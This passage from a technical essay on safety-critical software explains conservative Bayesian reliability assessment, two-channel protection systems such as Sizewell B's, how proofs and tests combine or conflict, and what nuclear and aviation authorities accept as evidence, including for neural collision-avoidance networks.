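If *m* is another 1.5 million, the formula gives about 97 per cent for the rare fault, with a rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, because that fault will probably cause no failure in these runs either. It gives almost 100 per cent for the frequent one, because the first tests would have exposed it. The lowest figure is 83 per cent, for a fault in between that causes one failure in about 1.7 million runs. The assessor can therefore rely on at least 83 per cent without knowing *q*. With a prior of 90 per cent, this minimum rises to 97 per cent.

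Bloomfield and Rushby use this method to argue that a feasible amount of testing can support demanding claims about conventional software. If assessors are 95 per cent sure that a program has no faults, and it runs for *n* hours without failing, the formula gives at least a 96 per cent chance that it will run for another 10*n* hours without failing. But the assessors could already claim at least 95 per cent before testing, since a fault-free program never fails. The tests mainly protect against the possibility that the program is faulty and fails often.

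Strigini and Povyakalo describe avionics software with a 90 per cent chance of containing no catastrophic fault. Few people would accept the remaining 10 per cent if a faulty version would crash one flight in 100, even though one might say that no catastrophe is expected in the life of the fleet, which is how the regulation describes the requirement. Tests can rule out such a high crash rate long before they can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹.

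The applicant needs even less testing if it first claims safety for only part of the fleet's life. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. A few aircraft might fly 100,000 hours in their first year, and 10,000 hours of tests would support a claim covering those hours. Experience from the first year then supports a claim about a larger fleet in the second. Koopman objects that early passengers run a greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but argue that the risk is tolerable from the beginning and that later experience only lowers the estimate of it.

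To use conservative inference for a network, an assessor needs a value for *t*, the prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this confidence difficult to justify for learned components. A proof could supply it for an exact property, but the assessor would have to allow for solver errors, rounding, and wrong assumptions about the aircraft. No standard gives a method for converting these doubts into a number.

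Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that an assumption is conservative only in relation to a particular claim. Assuming that any fault would cause a failure in almost every run sounds pessimistic, but under that assumption a single clean test practically proves that the component has no fault.

Small departures from independence between tests can have a large effect on a reliability assessment. Simulated encounters drawn separately from a model are nearly independent, but successive flight hours on the same route are not. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends Bayesian reliability assessment to dependent tests. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor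 who starts with weak evidence and reasons conservatively may become more doubtful as successes accumulate. The paper therefore advises assessors to gather enough other evidence before operational testing begins.

### A complex channel and a simple one

The probabilities are easier to handle if the guard is simple enough that it might be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analysed this arrangement in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. One of them had helped to assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which had two channels that could each shut down the reactor. The main channel ran about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that the code was free of faults. The second channel was hard-wired and much simpler.

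Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel fails when it is needed, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could ever make it fail. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The probability of a system failure is then at most *p*A × *p*B.

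The probability that the complex channel fails can be multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Imperfection is a permanent property of the simple channel, and whether that channel contains a fault does not affect whether the complex one fails on a given occasion. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels is normally wrong, because they seldom fail independently.

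The assessors' doubts can still be linked, for instance if both channels rely on the same mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate probability *C* and assume that the system always fails if they are justified. The limit becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B.

With 1 in 1,000 for the complex channel, 1 in 100 for imperfection and 1 in 100,000 for *C*, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 reduces the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total stays just above 1 in 100,000 because of *C*. More proofs or tests of either channel would then barely lower the total, so effort should go into the shared requirements.

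Assessors who prefer to state confidence levels can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95 per cent sure that *p*A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 per cent sure that *p*B is too, they can be 85 per cent sure that the product is below 1 in 100 million.

Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, even after years without a failure. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore extend the analysis to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

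An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of shutting down a reactor, so in Littlewood and Rushby's version for aircraft, another system must take over when a monitor raises an alarm that the main channel has broken a safety property. This limits what a monitor can do for a collision-avoidance network. Two of Bak and Tran's four published collisions happened only because the network ordered a turn, so a monitor that cancelled the turn would have prevented them. In the other two, the monitor would have had to supply a safe manoeuvre itself.

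False alarms can be dangerous too. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor met its requirements, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the failure.

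### When proof and test agree or disagree

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled the combination of a successful proof and a clean test record, and found that the two together usually justify more confidence than either alone. In one plausible example, adding the second kind of evidence cut the assessor's doubt to a third of its previous level. But they also found cases in which entirely favourable evidence lowered confidence.

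A successful proof can lower the probability that a program is safe. Suppose 100 programs have passed their tests and 90 of them are safe. Of the safe programs, 45 follow a correct specification. The other 45 had faulty specifications, but their programmers departed from them and wrote safe code. The ten unsafe programs follow faulty specifications exactly. A prover that compares each program with its specification approves 45 safe programs and all ten unsafe ones, so 82 per cent of the programs with a proof are safe, compared with 90 per cent of the original 100. Few real projects have such poor specifications, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on how often the effect occurs. Still, it is a reason to have different people write the formal properties and the test oracle.

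If a test contradicts a proof, substitution offers no way to weigh one against the other. Suppose the proved limiter moved the elevator by 600 in one cycle during an integration test. The compiler, the prover, an assumption about the inputs or the test equipment must be at fault, and the applicant cannot claim the objective until engineers find out which.

In an assurance case, the failure is a defeater, and the claim it contradicts helps to locate the problem. If a simulated intruder turns at 2 degrees per second and an NMAC follows, claim 2 still holds because the proof did not cover that encounter, but engineers must recalculate claim 4. By the same statistics as the rule of three, one failure in 3,000 runs raises the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000. If the intruder was flying straight, either claim 2 is false or the simulator is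 wrong, and the top claim has no support until engineers determine which.

The probabilistic method is strictest when the claim is perfection. A fault-free component cannot fail, so one genuine failure or one confirmed counterexample from a solver reduces *t* to zero, however many clean runs came before. Littlewood and Rushby write that a channel claimed to be perfect must then be replaced entirely. For a network, this means retraining or correcting it, repeating the proofs and restarting the count of clean runs.

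### What authorities accept

The nuclear industry has gone furthest in quantifying software reliability. At Sizewell B, the main protection channel had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, whatever the evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo mention plans for statistical tests of the protection system in the newer European Pressurised Reactor. Littlewood and Wright write that a failure during such tests would be unacceptable in the British nuclear industry, even if the results still met the statistical target. They also cite the British defence standard Def Stan 00-55, which suggested supporting a safety claim with both a proof of correctness and statistical tests.

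Accepting a measured failure rate differs from accepting a probability that software is perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo wrote in 2013 that many authors had argued for using such probabilistic claims of correctness, but that practitioners had not adopted them.

In aviation, no authority appears to accept such a calculation as evidence for software. The nearest equivalent is an architectural rule in ARP4754, the industry guidelines for aircraft systems. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the guidelines suggest that a Level C channel with a Level A monitor can meet the needs of a Level A system. They offer their mathematics as a justification for such rules, but applicants use the rule without calculating anything. It is uncertain whether the rule can be used for networks, because EASA's Issue 02 does not allow such trade-offs inside the AI part of a system. EASA asks for measured error rates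 under LM-09 but provides no formula for combining them with a proof.

Assurance cases have better prospects. Holloway and Graydon concluded in 2018 that an alternative to DO-178C based on them "seems feasible", though their report is not FAA policy. An international group has since reduced the existing standards to three Overarching Properties, which require that the specification capture what the system needs to do, that the implementation be correct, and that anything extra in the implementation be harmless. Daw, Beecher and colleagues (2021) reported that NASA, the FAA and industry were evaluating these properties as a basis for approving alternative methods. An applicant who used them would have to argue that each property holds, and could support that argument with both proofs and tests.
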